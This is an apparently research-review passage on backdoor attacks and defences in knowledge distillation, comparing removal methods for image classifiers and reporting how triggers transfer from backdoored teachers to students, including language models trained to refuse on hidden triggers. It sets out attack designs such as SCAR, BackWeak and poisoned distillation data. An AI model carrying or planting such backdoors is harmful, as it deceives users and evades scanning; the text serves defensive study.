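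A teacher without a backdoor is not necessarily better. Li and colleagues trained one from scratch on the 2,500 clean images, and it reached only 61.21% accuracy. Its student resisted BadNets about as well as before, with an attack success rate of 4.55%, but its clean accuracy was 74.53% instead of 81.17%.

### Matching the relations between layers

NAD compares each of the student's attention maps only with the teacher's map at the same depth. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also compare maps from different depths. Their method (ARGD) treats a network's attention maps as the nodes of a graph. An edge connects each pair of nodes, and its weight is the distance between the two maps. ARGD adds three terms to the cross-entropy:

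- The node loss is NAD's distance between corresponding maps.
- The edge loss is the average squared difference between the teacher's edge weights and the student's.
- The embedding loss compares every student map with every teacher map, and learns during training how much each pair should count.

For one image with a BadNets trigger, the edge between the first two depths had a weight of 0.890 in the teacher, 0.984 in a student trained with NAD, and 0.913 in a student trained with ARGD. The ARGD student had been trained to match the teacher's edge weight.

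Xia and colleagues added the terms one at a time and averaged the results over six attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 5% clean data:

| Training | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.53 | 81.66 |
| Fine-tuning only | 6.29 | 79.31 |
| With node loss (equivalent to NAD) | 5.70 | 79.04 |
| With node and edge losses | 3.03 | 79.88 |
| With all three (ARGD) | 2.41 | 80.38 |

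Most of ARGD's gain over NAD comes from the edge loss. The gain is smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that ARGD reduces attack success by up to 94.85% relative to NAD, but that figure is for the blended attack, whose success rate fell from 2.33% to 0.12%. The average success rate fell by 3.3 percentage points, and fine-tuning alone had already left little of the backdoors to remove.

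ARGD has a clearer advantage over NAD when clean data are scarce. With 1% of the training set, attack success was 3.58% and clean accuracy was 76.57% after ARGD, compared with 6.38% and 64.06% after NAD.

### Distilling from unlabelled images

Both NAD and ARGD need labels to fine-tune the teacher. Pang and colleagues need no labels because they use the backdoored network itself as the teacher. They first reset some of the student's weights to random values, since an exact copy of the teacher would already produce the same outputs and training would not change it.

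In their standard classifier, ResNet-18, they replaced 1% of the weights in the shallowest layers and 27% in the deepest blocks, or roughly 20% overall. They set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for defence and gave each method 2,500 of them. To test their rule, they replaced the same overall share of weights in three different ways:

| Weights replaced | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
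| More in deep layers | 3.74 | 91.59 |
| Same share in every layer | 3.87 | 91.39 |
| More in shallow layers | 2.11 | 86.30 |

Favouring the deep layers was hardly better than treating all layers alike, so the layer-by-layer rule matters less than Pang and colleagues' plots of the networks' features suggested. But replacing too many shallow weights lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Pang and colleagues do not report a run in which the student kept all its weights.

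Soft labels were not essential. When the student learned only the class that the teacher predicted (a hard label), average attack success was 2.77% and clean accuracy was 90.50%. The difference in attack success between soft and hard labels comes from WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, which succeeded 9.86% of the time after distillation with soft labels and 3.16% with hard labels. With soft labels and twice as many images, its success rate rose to 16.67%. Soft labels may therefore pass on part of this backdoor, although Pang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

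The choice of images matters more when they come from another source. When the method used 2,500 small photographs from the Tiny-ImageNet collection, the blended attack still succeeded 61.75% of the time. With road signs, WaNet still succeeded 83.89% of the time, and average clean accuracy fell to 82.59%. A more varied set of 20,000 photographs from 1,000 classes worked better. The average attack success rate was 9.71%, and accuracy was no lower than with CIFAR-10 images.

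The method also works less well when the attacker has poisoned more of the training data. Raising the poisoned share from 10% to 20% increased BadNets' success rate after the defence from 3.0% to 19.3%, while the rate after NAD was only 1.6% at the higher share. Pang and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning biases the teacher towards the target class in general, and that the student inherits this bias even when distillation uses clean images.

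### Using a network's deepest layers as the teacher

Self-distillation removes the need for a separate teacher. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy* (2024), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues divide the backdoored network into parts and attach a small temporary classifier after each one. They then train the whole network on clean, labelled images with two kinds of loss. One penalises wrong labels from any classifier, shallow or deep. The other penalises differences between the attention map of each shallow branch and that of the deepest part, which acts as the teacher. After training, the defender removes the temporary classifiers.

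It is not obvious why this should work, since the deepest part has a backdoor too. Zhang and colleagues point to NAD, where a partly cleaned network helped to clean another. The temporary classifiers may matter more than the imitation, because they train the early layers directly to recognise objects in clean images. The paper's main results do not separate the two effects.

A second stage uses the poisoned training set without its labels. For each image, the network classifies a copy that has only been flipped or shifted. If the network is confident enough, it trains on a heavily distorted copy with that prediction as the label. For example, if the first stage has removed the backdoor, the network labels a stop sign with a yellow square as "stop", and the poisoned sample becomes a useful training example. If the backdoor is still there, the network labels the sign "speed limit", and training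 on that label reinforces the backdoor.

The tests show this dependence clearly. Without the first stage, the blended attack still succeeded 99.93% of the time. With both stages, it succeeded 0.93% of the time. Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.03 | 90.77 |
| First stage | 4.49 | 90.04 |
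| Both stages | 1.89 | 95.20 |

The second stage made the network more accurate than it had been before the defence. The competing defences received only the 5% of clean images, so this advantage comes from having more data and not necessarily from a better method. A customer who has only the finished network could use just the first stage.

One of the five attacks, ATTEQ-NN, positions its trigger to suit the images. Its success rate was 99.27% after NAD and 8.41% after the first stage of self-distillation.

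### Leaving out the labelled class

*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) builds on the observation that when a backdoored network misclassifies an image as the attacker's class, it often gives the correct class the second-highest probability. In a test with BadNets, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of poisoned images.

Their defender has the poisoned training set, controls training and also has some clean images. The defender first trains a network as usual, which gives it a backdoor, then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. For each image, this second step leaves out the class that the dataset gives as the label and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a picture of a dog has a trigger and the label "truck":

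| Class | First network's probability | Second network's training target |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.980 | left out |
| Dog | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| Cat | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Deer | 0.001 | 0.05 |

This step removes the false label, so "dog" has the highest remaining probability. For a clean image, the same step removes the correct label and leaves only information about similar classes, but clean accuracy fell by only 1.49 points on CIFAR-10. The second network apparently starts from the first one's weights, since this loss would not teach a new network to predict the labels.

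This step alone is a weak defence. Across six attacks, it lowered the average attack success rate from 94.43% to 78.31%. Most of the reduction came from the label-consistent attack, whose success rate fell from 99.97% to 45.89%.

Huo and Wolter also trained the second network on all the first network's probabilities, including the one for the labelled class, as in Papernot and colleagues' defensive distillation. In a plot of the network's internal features, the poisoned images then remained apart from the clean images of their true classes. This supports the view that defensive distillation would preserve a backdoor, although the evidence is only a plot for one attack.

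The rest of the method, mutual learning, uses the clean images to train both networks together. Both learn from the labels. The second network also learns from the first network's probabilities, at a temperature of 2, and the first also learns from the second's internal features. With 5% clean data, average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.30%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.02%. Fine-tuning on the same images left attack success at 13.19% and clean accuracy at 84.39%. Each pass of NT-ML's second step takes about twice as long as a pass of ordinary training, but there are only a third as many passes, so the step adds roughly 70% to the training time.

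Huo and Wolter also report how often the network classifies triggered images correctly. This matters for tasks such as reading road signs, where a wrong answer is a problem even if it isn't the attacker's chosen class. After the defence, the reflection attack succeeded only 3.62% of the time, but the network correctly classified just 43.67% of the altered images.

### Distilling from several untrusted models

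A defender who cannot trust any single supplier could buy networks from several. Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh (2025), in *Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation*, simulated seven suppliers whose networks all had backdoors with the same target class but different triggers. If an image contains one supplier's trigger, that supplier's network should misclassify it, but the other six should outvote that network.

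Instead of keeping all seven networks, they average the networks' logits on a small set of clean, labelled images. They train an intermediate network on these averages and the correct labels, then distil it into a smaller student on the same images. The results on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 clean images, were:

| Network | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven networks | 90.6 | 76.3 |
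| Vote on the most popular class | 5.1 | 83.1 |
| Vote using average probabilities | 12.0 | 83.9 |
| Intermediate network | 2.6 | 68.6 |
| Final student | 5.4 | 66.8 |

The final student was no safer than a simple vote and classified far fewer clean images correctly. It was less accurate than each of the seven backdoored networks. The method did much better on the easier MNIST digits, where attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the simple vote, and clean accuracy was 98.9%.

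The student's main advantage is that it has only 2.8 million parameters, compared with 57.4 million for all seven networks. Distillation might also help if the suppliers used the same trigger, because that trigger would fool most of the voting networks but would still be missing from the student's training images. Heydari and colleagues partly tested this by making three of the CIFAR-10 triggers similar. They did not distil a student from just one network, so their results do not show whether the other six were worth buying.

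### How do the methods compare?

The following averages are for CIFAR-10, except that NAD's include the reflection attack on road signs:

| Method | What the defender needs | Attacks | Attack success, before and after (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 5% clean data with labels | 6 | 99.0, 7.2 | 83.5, 80.8 |
| ARGD | 5% clean data with labels | 6 | 87.5, 2.4 | 81.7, 80.4 |
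| Random weights and distillation | 2,500 clean images without labels | 6 | 97.2, 3.7 | 92.7, 91.6 |
| Self-distillation, first stage | 5% clean data with labels | 5 | 97.0, 4.5 | 90.8, 90.0 |
| Self-distillation, both stages | The same, plus the poisoned training images | 5 | 97.0, 1.9 | 90.8, 95.2 |
| NT-ML | Control of training, the poisoned training set and 5% clean data with labels | 6 | 94.4, 3.3 | 91.1, 88.0 |
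| Seven untrusted models | Seven networks and 4,000 clean images with labels | 7 triggers | 90.6, 5.4 | 76.3, 66.8 |

These figures do not give a reliable ranking, because the researchers used different networks and versions of the attacks, and some defenders had much more data. Pang and colleagues trained 14 backdoored networks for each attack, with different target classes and random starting points, so their averages are probably the most stable.

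The repeated tests of NAD show how much such differences matter. Four later papers ran it alongside their own methods on CIFAR-10:

| Test | Network | No defence (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 99.04 | 37.36 | 7.22 |
| Xia and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 87.53 | 6.29 | 5.70 |
| Pang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 97.18 | 21.31 | 11.26 |
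| Huo and Wolter | ResNet-18 | 94.43 | 13.19 | 11.97 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 | 97.03 | 60.62 | 49.49 |

NAD beat fine-tuning by 30 points in its designers' tests but by only 0.6 to 11 points in later tests by other researchers. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues adjusted β for each attack, and the later researchers were all comparing NAD with their own methods.

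The choice of attacks also matters, because a low average success rate can hide an attack that often still succeeds. NAD reduced the success rate of BadNets to below 5% in all five papers. It reduced that of the label-consistent attack to 9.18% in the original tests, but the attack still succeeded 52.74% of the time in Pang and colleagues' tests and 44.86% in Huo and Wolter's.

Results for other kinds of defence also vary. Adversarial neuron pruning involves no distillation and removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. After pruning, attacks still succeeded an average of 1.56% of the time in Pang and colleagues' tests, 11.82% in Huo and Wolter's and 18.42% in Zhang and colleagues'. According to Heydari and colleagues, results from the independent benchmark BackdoorBench (2022) also showed that no single defence works well against every attack, especially against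 unfamiliar triggers.

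## When does a backdoor survive distillation or enter through it?

Pang and colleagues, among others, could remove backdoors by distillation because they had clean images similar to the network's training data. With such images, most ordinary backdoors largely disappear. A backdoor can survive if the defender has to distil on other inputs, or if the attacker designed it to survive distillation. A student can also acquire a backdoor even if its teacher has none, if an attacker has tampered with the distillation data.

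### Distillation without the original data

Many organisations share a trained network but not its training data, for example because privacy laws protect images of faces or medical records. Data-free distillation replaces the missing images with synthetic or unrelated ones. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this passes on backdoors. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different backdoor and 10% of its training data poisoned, and distilled students from them in four ways:

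- Clean distillation uses 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.
- ZSKT trains a second network to generate images on which teacher and student disagree.
- CMI also searches for disagreement, but adds objectives that make the images look more realistic.
- The last method uses patches cut from a single large image that has nothing to do with CIFAR-10.

Each of the three data-free methods passed on between three and eight of the ten backdoors with a success rate above 90%. For ZSKT, with and without a defence that the same researchers designed, the attack success rates included:

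| Trigger | Clean distillation (%) | ZSKT (%) | ZSKT with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, grid | 4.3 | 96.9 | 0.7 |
| Trojan, 3 × 3 square | 1.7 | 96.8 | 33.3 |
| Trojan, watermark | 11.1 | 93.9 | 22.5 |
| Blended | 4.3 | 74.4 | 23.1 |
| Trojan, 8 × 8 square | 17.8 | 57.2 | 9.3 |
| BadNets, square | 9.1 | 37.8 | 1.9 |
| Label-consistent | 2.1 | 17.5 | 10.2 |
| Sinusoidal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

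Clean distillation was much safer, but the 8 × 8 Trojan still succeeded 17.8% of the time. The student's ordinary mistakes would account for only about 3% if they were spread evenly over the wrong classes.

Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread over the whole image, such as the sinusoidal one, transfer poorly in data-free distillation. But the watermark and blended triggers also cover much of the image, and both transferred. Transfer also depends on the teacher. With a 40-layer teacher instead of a 16-layer one, the BadNets grid attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time after ZSKT. On German road signs, every backdoor they tried transferred.

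### Why inputs without a trigger can carry a backdoor

ZSKT trains a generator to produce images on which teacher and student disagree, and a backdoor is a large source of disagreement. Suppose a student that has not learned the backdoor gives a stop sign a probability of 0.8 for "stop" and 0.2 for "speed limit", with or without a yellow square. The teacher returns (0.9, 0.1) for the plain sign and (0.01, 0.99) for the sign with the square. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student is about 0.04 for the plain sign and 1.54 with the square, roughly 40 times as much. Training to increase this divergence can therefore push the generator towards patterns that activate the backdoor. The student then trains on those images with the teacher's responses as labels.

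This argument shows only that it is possible for the generator to find the backdoor. The synthetic images do not visibly contain the original trigger, and the backdoor still transferred when CMI made the images more realistic.

The patches from an unrelated image need a different explanation, because the teacher plays no part in choosing them. Hong and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar inputs, about which the teacher is unsure, partly activate the same neurons as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's logits for triggered images from those for clean images, then applied it to the teacher's logits for the patches. The number of patches it labelled as poisoned was three to four times as high for the watermark backdoor, which transferred to the student, as for a nearly invisible backdoor, which did not. This supports the explanation, but it compares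 only two backdoors, and the same test gave no clear result for synthetic images.

### Scoring samples by shuffling channels

The defence of Hong and colleagues looks for suspicious samples before the student learns from them. It relies on earlier evidence that a trigger strongly activates a few channels in a network's deep layers, while ordinary images depend on many. The defender makes copies of the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in their last five convolutional layers. This ruins most predictions on clean images but may leave the path from the trigger to the target class intact. With T for the teacher's probabilities and T̃ for the shuffled version's, the score is:

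S(x) = log KL(T̃(x) ‖ T(x))

A low score is suspicious because it means shuffling hardly changed the prediction. If the teacher returns (0.9, 0.1) for a plain stop sign and the shuffled copy returns (0.3, 0.7), the score is about 0.03. If they return (0.01, 0.99) and (0.05, 0.95) for a sign with the trigger, the score is about −3.2.

With ZSKT and CMI, the defender penalizes suspicious images in the generator's objective. With patches from an existing image, the defender keeps suspicious patches but gives them less weight, since discarding them could leave too little data.

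Some random shuffles don't expose the trigger. The defender has no known poisoned samples for testing a shuffle, so Hong and colleagues check whether at least 2% of the distillation data, an unusually large share, scores more than three standard deviations below the mean. They try up to eight shuffles. If none passes, they rely on a second step near the end of training, which searches for the single change that most alters the student's outputs when applied to many images, then trains the student to ignore it.

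With the check deliberately skipped, shuffling alone lowered the watermark attack's success rate from 93.9% to 57.0%, and adding the second step lowered it to 22.5%. Against the BadNets grid, the success rate was 0.3% with shuffling alone and 76.2% with the second step alone. The full defence lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 11 points with ZSKT. An attacker might also avoid a low score by spreading a backdoor over many channels, because the score is based on the assumption that a backdoor uses few.

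### Backdoors designed to survive clean distillation

Attackers who expect a customer to distil their network can design a backdoor to survive it. *INK* (2023) reports that four ordinary backdoors mostly failed after several kinds of distillation, while one designed to be inherited worked at least as well in the student as in the teacher. It describes the backdoored teacher as a "poisoned labeler", which gives harmful labels to unaltered images. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors in language models also transfer poorly on clean data, and looks for ones that transfer well.

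Ge and colleagues introduced the first backdoor of this kind, ADBA, in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). The attacker trains the teacher alongside a "shadow" student that imitates the customer's distillation, and adjusts the trigger so that it works on both. They report average success rates against students of 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on road signs.

A high success rate in the student does not prove that a backdoor has passed from the teacher, however. If the attacker optimises the trigger, it may become a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools many networks on many images without any tampering. Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, tested this by applying triggers to networks that had never had a backdoor. They reimplemented ADBA, whose code was not public, and compared it with their own attack, BackWeak, which uses a fainter trigger.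 The students were MobileNetV2 networks distilled on clean images that the attacker had not seen:

| Images and attack | Success on clean student (%) | Success on student of backdoored teacher (%) | Teacher's clean accuracy, before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 95.64 | 91.62 | 90.63, 73.75 |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 3.73 | 97.50 | 90.63, 87.97 |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 0.77 | 62.02 | 74.09, 27.34 |
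| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 2.49 | 81.43 | 74.09, 71.72 |

(ImageNet-50 consists of 50 classes from ImageNet.)

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger fooled the clean student more often than the student of the backdoored teacher, so backdooring the teacher did not help the attack. On the larger ImageNet images, the trigger had no effect on clean networks, and the attack worked only by badly damaging the teacher. These results do not show that the original ADBA has the same problem, since its designers may have used different settings.

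BackWeak is better evidence that distilling on clean data can fail to keep a backdoor out of the student. Its trigger hardly affects clean networks, yet after distillation it succeeded between 61% and 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the student and the kind of distillation, and between 70% and 99% on ImageNet-50. Wang and Zhao suggest that the attack makes only small changes to a finished teacher, and that these tie the backdoor to features the network uses for its normal task. The teacher's soft labels for clean images would then carry a trace of the backdoor. Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing 3s makes this explanation plausible, but Wang and Zhao offer it as a supposition.

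### Backdoors in a teacher's internal features

Training the student to match the teacher's hidden layers gives a backdoor another way to pass from teacher to student. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tested three attacks against feature distillation. On CIFAR-100, the CKD attack, which ties the trigger to particular neurons, succeeded against the students more than 93% of the time. The latent backdoor attack, which ties the trigger to a middle layer, succeeded about 75% of the time. The third attack, which does neither, succeeded 21% to 24% of the time.

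Their defence, RobustKD, starts from a difference in the variance of the networks' features. Four feature values of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a variance of 0, and values of (0, 0, 0, 4) have the same mean but a variance of 3. In backdoored networks, the variance was typically at least 30% higher than in clean ones, perhaps because the network concentrates on a small part of the image. RobustKD therefore adds a correction to the teacher's features:

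F′ = F + p · m

Here F is the original features, p is a learned tensor of the same size, and m sets the strength of the correction. The defender adjusts the correction to lower the variance of the corrected features, F′, while the teacher still classifies clean images correctly. The student then learns from F′ instead of F.

Across four image datasets, the CKD and latent backdoor attacks succeeded between 49% and 96% of the time after ordinary feature distillation, and between 0.7% and 10.5% after RobustKD. The students lost about 2.5 points of clean accuracy on average. The correction has to cover every layer the student imitates. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the last layer, between 20% and 69% of the backdoor remained.

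An adaptive version of CKD that no longer raised the variance succeeded against RobustKD 13% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 13% for the original CKD on the same kinds of student. The defence therefore does not depend entirely on the raised variance that it was designed to use.

The tests gave the defender an advantage because the procedure chooses m using both clean accuracy and attack success rate. A defender who has only clean images does not know the trigger and cannot measure attack success rate. The choice of m has a limited effect, though, since RobustKD still removed at least 70% of the backdoor at every setting tested. RobustKD is designed for feature distillation and would need changes to work with methods that match only the teacher's outputs.

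### A clean teacher with poisoned distillation data

A trusted teacher seems to protect the student even if the distillation data are poisoned. Suppose an attacker adds a white square to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog". A clean teacher still predicts "deer", so a student trained only on the teacher's soft labels doesn't learn from the false hard label.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, got round this protection with adversarial examples. Their attacker first alters the picture slightly so that the clean teacher takes the deer for a frog, then adds the square and checks that the teacher still predicts "frog", so that the soft and hard labels agree. The student sees many such pictures. The alterations differ but the square is always the same, so the student learns to associate the square with frogs.

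They distilled from a ResNet-18 into a student with about half as many parameters, at a temperature of 5. In the student's loss, a factor λ sets how much the soft labels count compared with the hard ones, and at λ = 1 only the soft labels count. They then tested the student on ordinary pictures of deer with the square and no other alteration. On CIFAR-10, the square succeeded this often:

| How the attacker altered the pictures | Attack success, λ = 0.5 (%) | Attack success, λ = 1 (%) |
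|---|---|---|
| No poisoned data | 4 | 3 |
| PGD | 99 | 99 |
| One-pixel attack | 82 | 56 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 68 | 24 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 13 | 6 |

A conventional backdoor attack, which used false labels but no adversarially altered images, succeeded nearly every time at λ = 0 and almost never at λ = 1. A clean teacher's soft labels therefore protect against ordinary poisoning, but not against images made to fool that teacher.

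The Carlini-Wagner attack finds closer adversarial examples than the other attacks, but it was the least effective at planting a backdoor. Ma and colleagues explain that the student needs a stable signal from the teacher, and that some alterations are easier to learn than the square. An attack that minimises the distance to the original image may also only just change the teacher's prediction, so that the soft label still gives "deer" a high probability. PGD makes the teacher much more confident in its new prediction.

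By default, the attacker added a poisoned copy of every deer image to the training set, which put 5,000 images on top of the original 50,000. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues replaced images with poisoned versions instead of adding copies. With 10% of the deer images poisoned (500 images, or 1% of the dataset), the attack still succeeded about 75% of the time. Making the student smaller did not help, since students with 3 million to 11 million parameters all had attack success rates of at least 99%.

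For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that looked like chihuahuas but that the teacher classified as Egyptian cats. At λ = 0.5, the trigger succeeded 94% to 98% of the time for three combinations of teacher and student. One student distilled without poisoned data also classified 39% of chihuahuas with the square as Egyptian cats, so some of the attack's success there came from ordinary confusion between the two classes.

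The experiments covered one pair of classes per dataset, and the CIFAR-10 students were only about 60% to 82% accurate on clean images, well below what a ResNet-18 normally achieves. The attacker has to know how the teacher responds to each image, which is easy if the teacher is a public model. An adversarially trained teacher, which would be harder to fool with small changes, would probably make the attack more difficult, but Ma and colleagues did not test one. They also suggest, but did not test, rejecting images whose predicted class changes after a small transformation and looking for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class.

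### Backdoors that appear only in the student

Model-sharing platforms increasingly scan networks for backdoors before publishing them. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SCAR, an attack that hides a backdoor in a teacher model. The teacher passes such a scan because it classifies triggered images correctly. The backdoor becomes active only in students distilled from the teacher, even when the distillation data is clean.

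In the SCAR attack, the attacker trains the teacher while simulating its distillation into a student. The goal is a teacher that classifies both clean and triggered images correctly, and a student that classifies clean images correctly but assigns triggered ones to the target class. Each change to the teacher affects what the student learns, so the attacker estimates that effect to decide how to adjust the teacher. Chen, Li and colleagues report that SCAR works across several datasets, architectures and kinds of distillation, and that existing detection methods miss it. They recommend always testing the student for backdoors, even if the teacher has passed such tests.

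Wang and Zhao doubt that SCAR plants a backdoor at all. They built a simplified version that leaves out the simulated distillation. It finds a trigger that fools ordinary networks, then trains the teacher to resist that trigger. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on how much the trigger could change each pixel value, the results were:

| Limit on trigger | Rise in target class's probability on a clean teacher (points) | Attack success on the modified teacher (%) | Attack success on its students (%) |
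|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 4.5–4.9 |
| 16/255 | 69.7 | 1.4 | 29.9–34.0 |
| 24/255 | 88.0 | 1.5 | 61.2–68.5 |
| 32/255 | 89.8 | 1.5 | 84.2–88.1 |

The attack worked on students only when the trigger already fooled a clean teacher. With BackWeak's fainter trigger, the attack succeeded about 2% of the time. In the simplified version, the teacher becomes robust to one pattern, but the student does not acquire that robustness. Goldblum and colleagues found a similar loss of robustness when they distilled adversarially trained teachers on unaltered images.

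Wang and Zhao left out the simulated distillation, so they have not shown that the full version of SCAR works in the same way. But they point out that in Chen, Li and colleagues' own tests, the attack failed when a simple patch replaced the optimised trigger. If the optimised trigger fools ordinary networks anyway, replacing the suspect teacher with a clean one would not protect the student, but training the student on adversarially altered images might.

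### Can a low attack success rate hide a backdoor?

The modified teacher in the last row of the table had an attack success rate of 1.5%, but its students had rates of at least 84%. Defensive distillation similarly had a low rate against the original JSMA and a high one against Carlini and Wagner's repaired version. In both cases, the low rate showed only that the attack had failed in one test, and a different test revealed the weakness. The causes differ, because defensive distillation hid the gradients from the attacker, whereas the modified teacher actually resists the trigger.

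Attack success rate can also be misleading because it counts only the predicted class. Suppose that, for a stop sign with the trigger, one network gives "stop" a logit of 10 and "speed limit" a logit of 1, while another gives them 10 and 9.5. The attack fails on both, but a small change to the second network could make it succeed. Before designing SCAR, Chen, Li and colleagues tried to exploit this by training an ADBA teacher until the correct class was only slightly ahead on triggered images. They expected distillation to bring the backdoor back in the student, but it often didn't, so a narrow lead is only a warning sign that a backdoor may return.

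The success rates for NAD, ARGD and the other removal methods mostly come from applying the original trigger straight after the defence, so they don't show whether a cleaned network would regain its backdoor in later training or respond to a slightly different trigger. To test whether the backdoor returns, researchers could train the cleaned network and one that never had a backdoor on the same few poisoned samples. Any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned samples, so part of the old backdoor would seem to have survived only if the cleaned network learned it faster.

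Tests of transfer also need a control, because the trigger may fool networks that have no backdoor. Hong and colleagues' experiments include one, although they were designed for another purpose. Their BadNets grid trigger succeeded 96.9% of the time after ZSKT but only 4.3% after clean distillation from the same teacher. A pattern that fooled networks in general should have worked on both students, so the ZSKT student must have learned the backdoor during distillation.

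## Does distillation remove backdoors from language models?

Distillation has removed backdoors from language models in several tests, but the defenders in those tests had clean prompts and either a clean teacher trained for the same task or an input that contained the trigger. A developer who distils a suspect model into a new student without either of these may or may not pass on the backdoor, depending largely on whether the student learns from the suspect model's text or from its probabilities.

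### One label becomes many

No set of clean prompts covers everything a language model might do. An image classifier returns one set of probabilities per image, whereas a language model returns one for every token it writes. The vocabulary of a small version of Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144 entries, which allows about 10⁷⁶ different 14-token answers. A backdoor's trigger can be a rare string, an ordinary phrase or a sentence structure, and the response the attacker wants can be a refusal, a brand name or malicious code.

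Developers distil language models in two main ways. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher generated, so every token is a hard label. In logit distillation, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which gives it a soft label at every position.

The large output space also makes attack success harder to measure, because a student can learn to refuse without learning the attacker's exact sentence. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), a search for that sentence found it in none of the students' answers, but a language model judge classed 85.5% of one student's answers to triggered prompts as refusals. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled answers.

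### Probabilities carry more than text

Mansurov and colleagues trained two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled each teacher into a student of the same size and a smaller one, using 3,000 ordinary questions without the full trigger. Three triggers were a rare word or a number. The fourth combined three common words ("name", "difference" and "many"), following the design in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. Each of those words is frequent in the distillation data, although the combination is rare. The students refused this share of triggered prompts:

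| Student | Common words, learned from text (%) | Common words, learned from probabilities (%) | Other triggers, learned from probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0 | 69.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0 | 56.5 | 22.2 |

(The last column averages three triggers.)

Students trained on the teacher's text refused about as often as models that were never trained on its outputs. Suppose the word "name" alone raises the teacher's probability of starting a refusal from 0.1% to 2%. The teacher's written answer will almost always look normal, but its probabilities will show the increase every time. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the differences between individual triggers are uncertain, but the gap between students trained on text and students trained on probabilities appears in both model families.

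*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) warns of the same risk when the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the training signal for it.

*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Its students also learned partly from probabilities, yet they learned nothing specific to the trigger, the rare string "tq", when the distillation data contained no triggered prompts. But Sumit and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it began with the exact refusal sentence, and this kind of scoring missed every inherited refusal in the other experiment. Their students may have been free of the backdoor, or may have refused in other words.

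### When the distillation prompts contain the trigger

Sumit and colleagues mainly studied what happens when an attacker gets triggered prompts into the distillation data. They put "tq" into 150 of 3,000 prompts, either at the end or at a random position, and tested whether students refused on "tq" more often than on six other two-letter strings. They call this difference selectivity. They also trained students without any teacher, on human-written answers to the clean prompts and the refusal sentence for the triggered ones. Teachers had 3 or 4 billion parameters and students 0.5 or 1 billion:

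| Model family, trigger position | Teacher's refusals: "tq", other strings (%) | Distilled student's refusals: "tq", other strings (%) | Selectivity: distilled, no teacher (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, end | 99.5, 99.0 | 95.0, 43.7 | 51.3, 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2, end | 100, 70.6 | 96.9, 5.8 | 91.0, 88.6 |
| Gemma 3, end | 99.7, 13.1 | 97.4, 16.9 | 80.5, 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5, random | 96.3, 51.4 | 16.1, 18.6 | −2.6, −1.2 |
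| Llama 3.2, random | 99.5, 38.3 | 47.4, 28.4 | 19.0, 3.0 |
| Gemma 3, random | 99.9, 14.1 | 79.2, 25.5 | 53.7, 9.8 |

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. The 150 poisoned examples were enough to implant it, so replacing the suspect teacher would not have protected them. Only the small Qwen student needed its teacher to learn the backdoor, and most of the teacher's effect came through its text. Qwen students trained on that text without the probabilities refused on "tq" 62% of the time, compared with about 10% without a teacher. Both groups were trained on the same refusals to triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the 2,850 clean answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a teacher's style is easier for a student to learn than human writing, which leaves the student more capacity for the poisoned examples.

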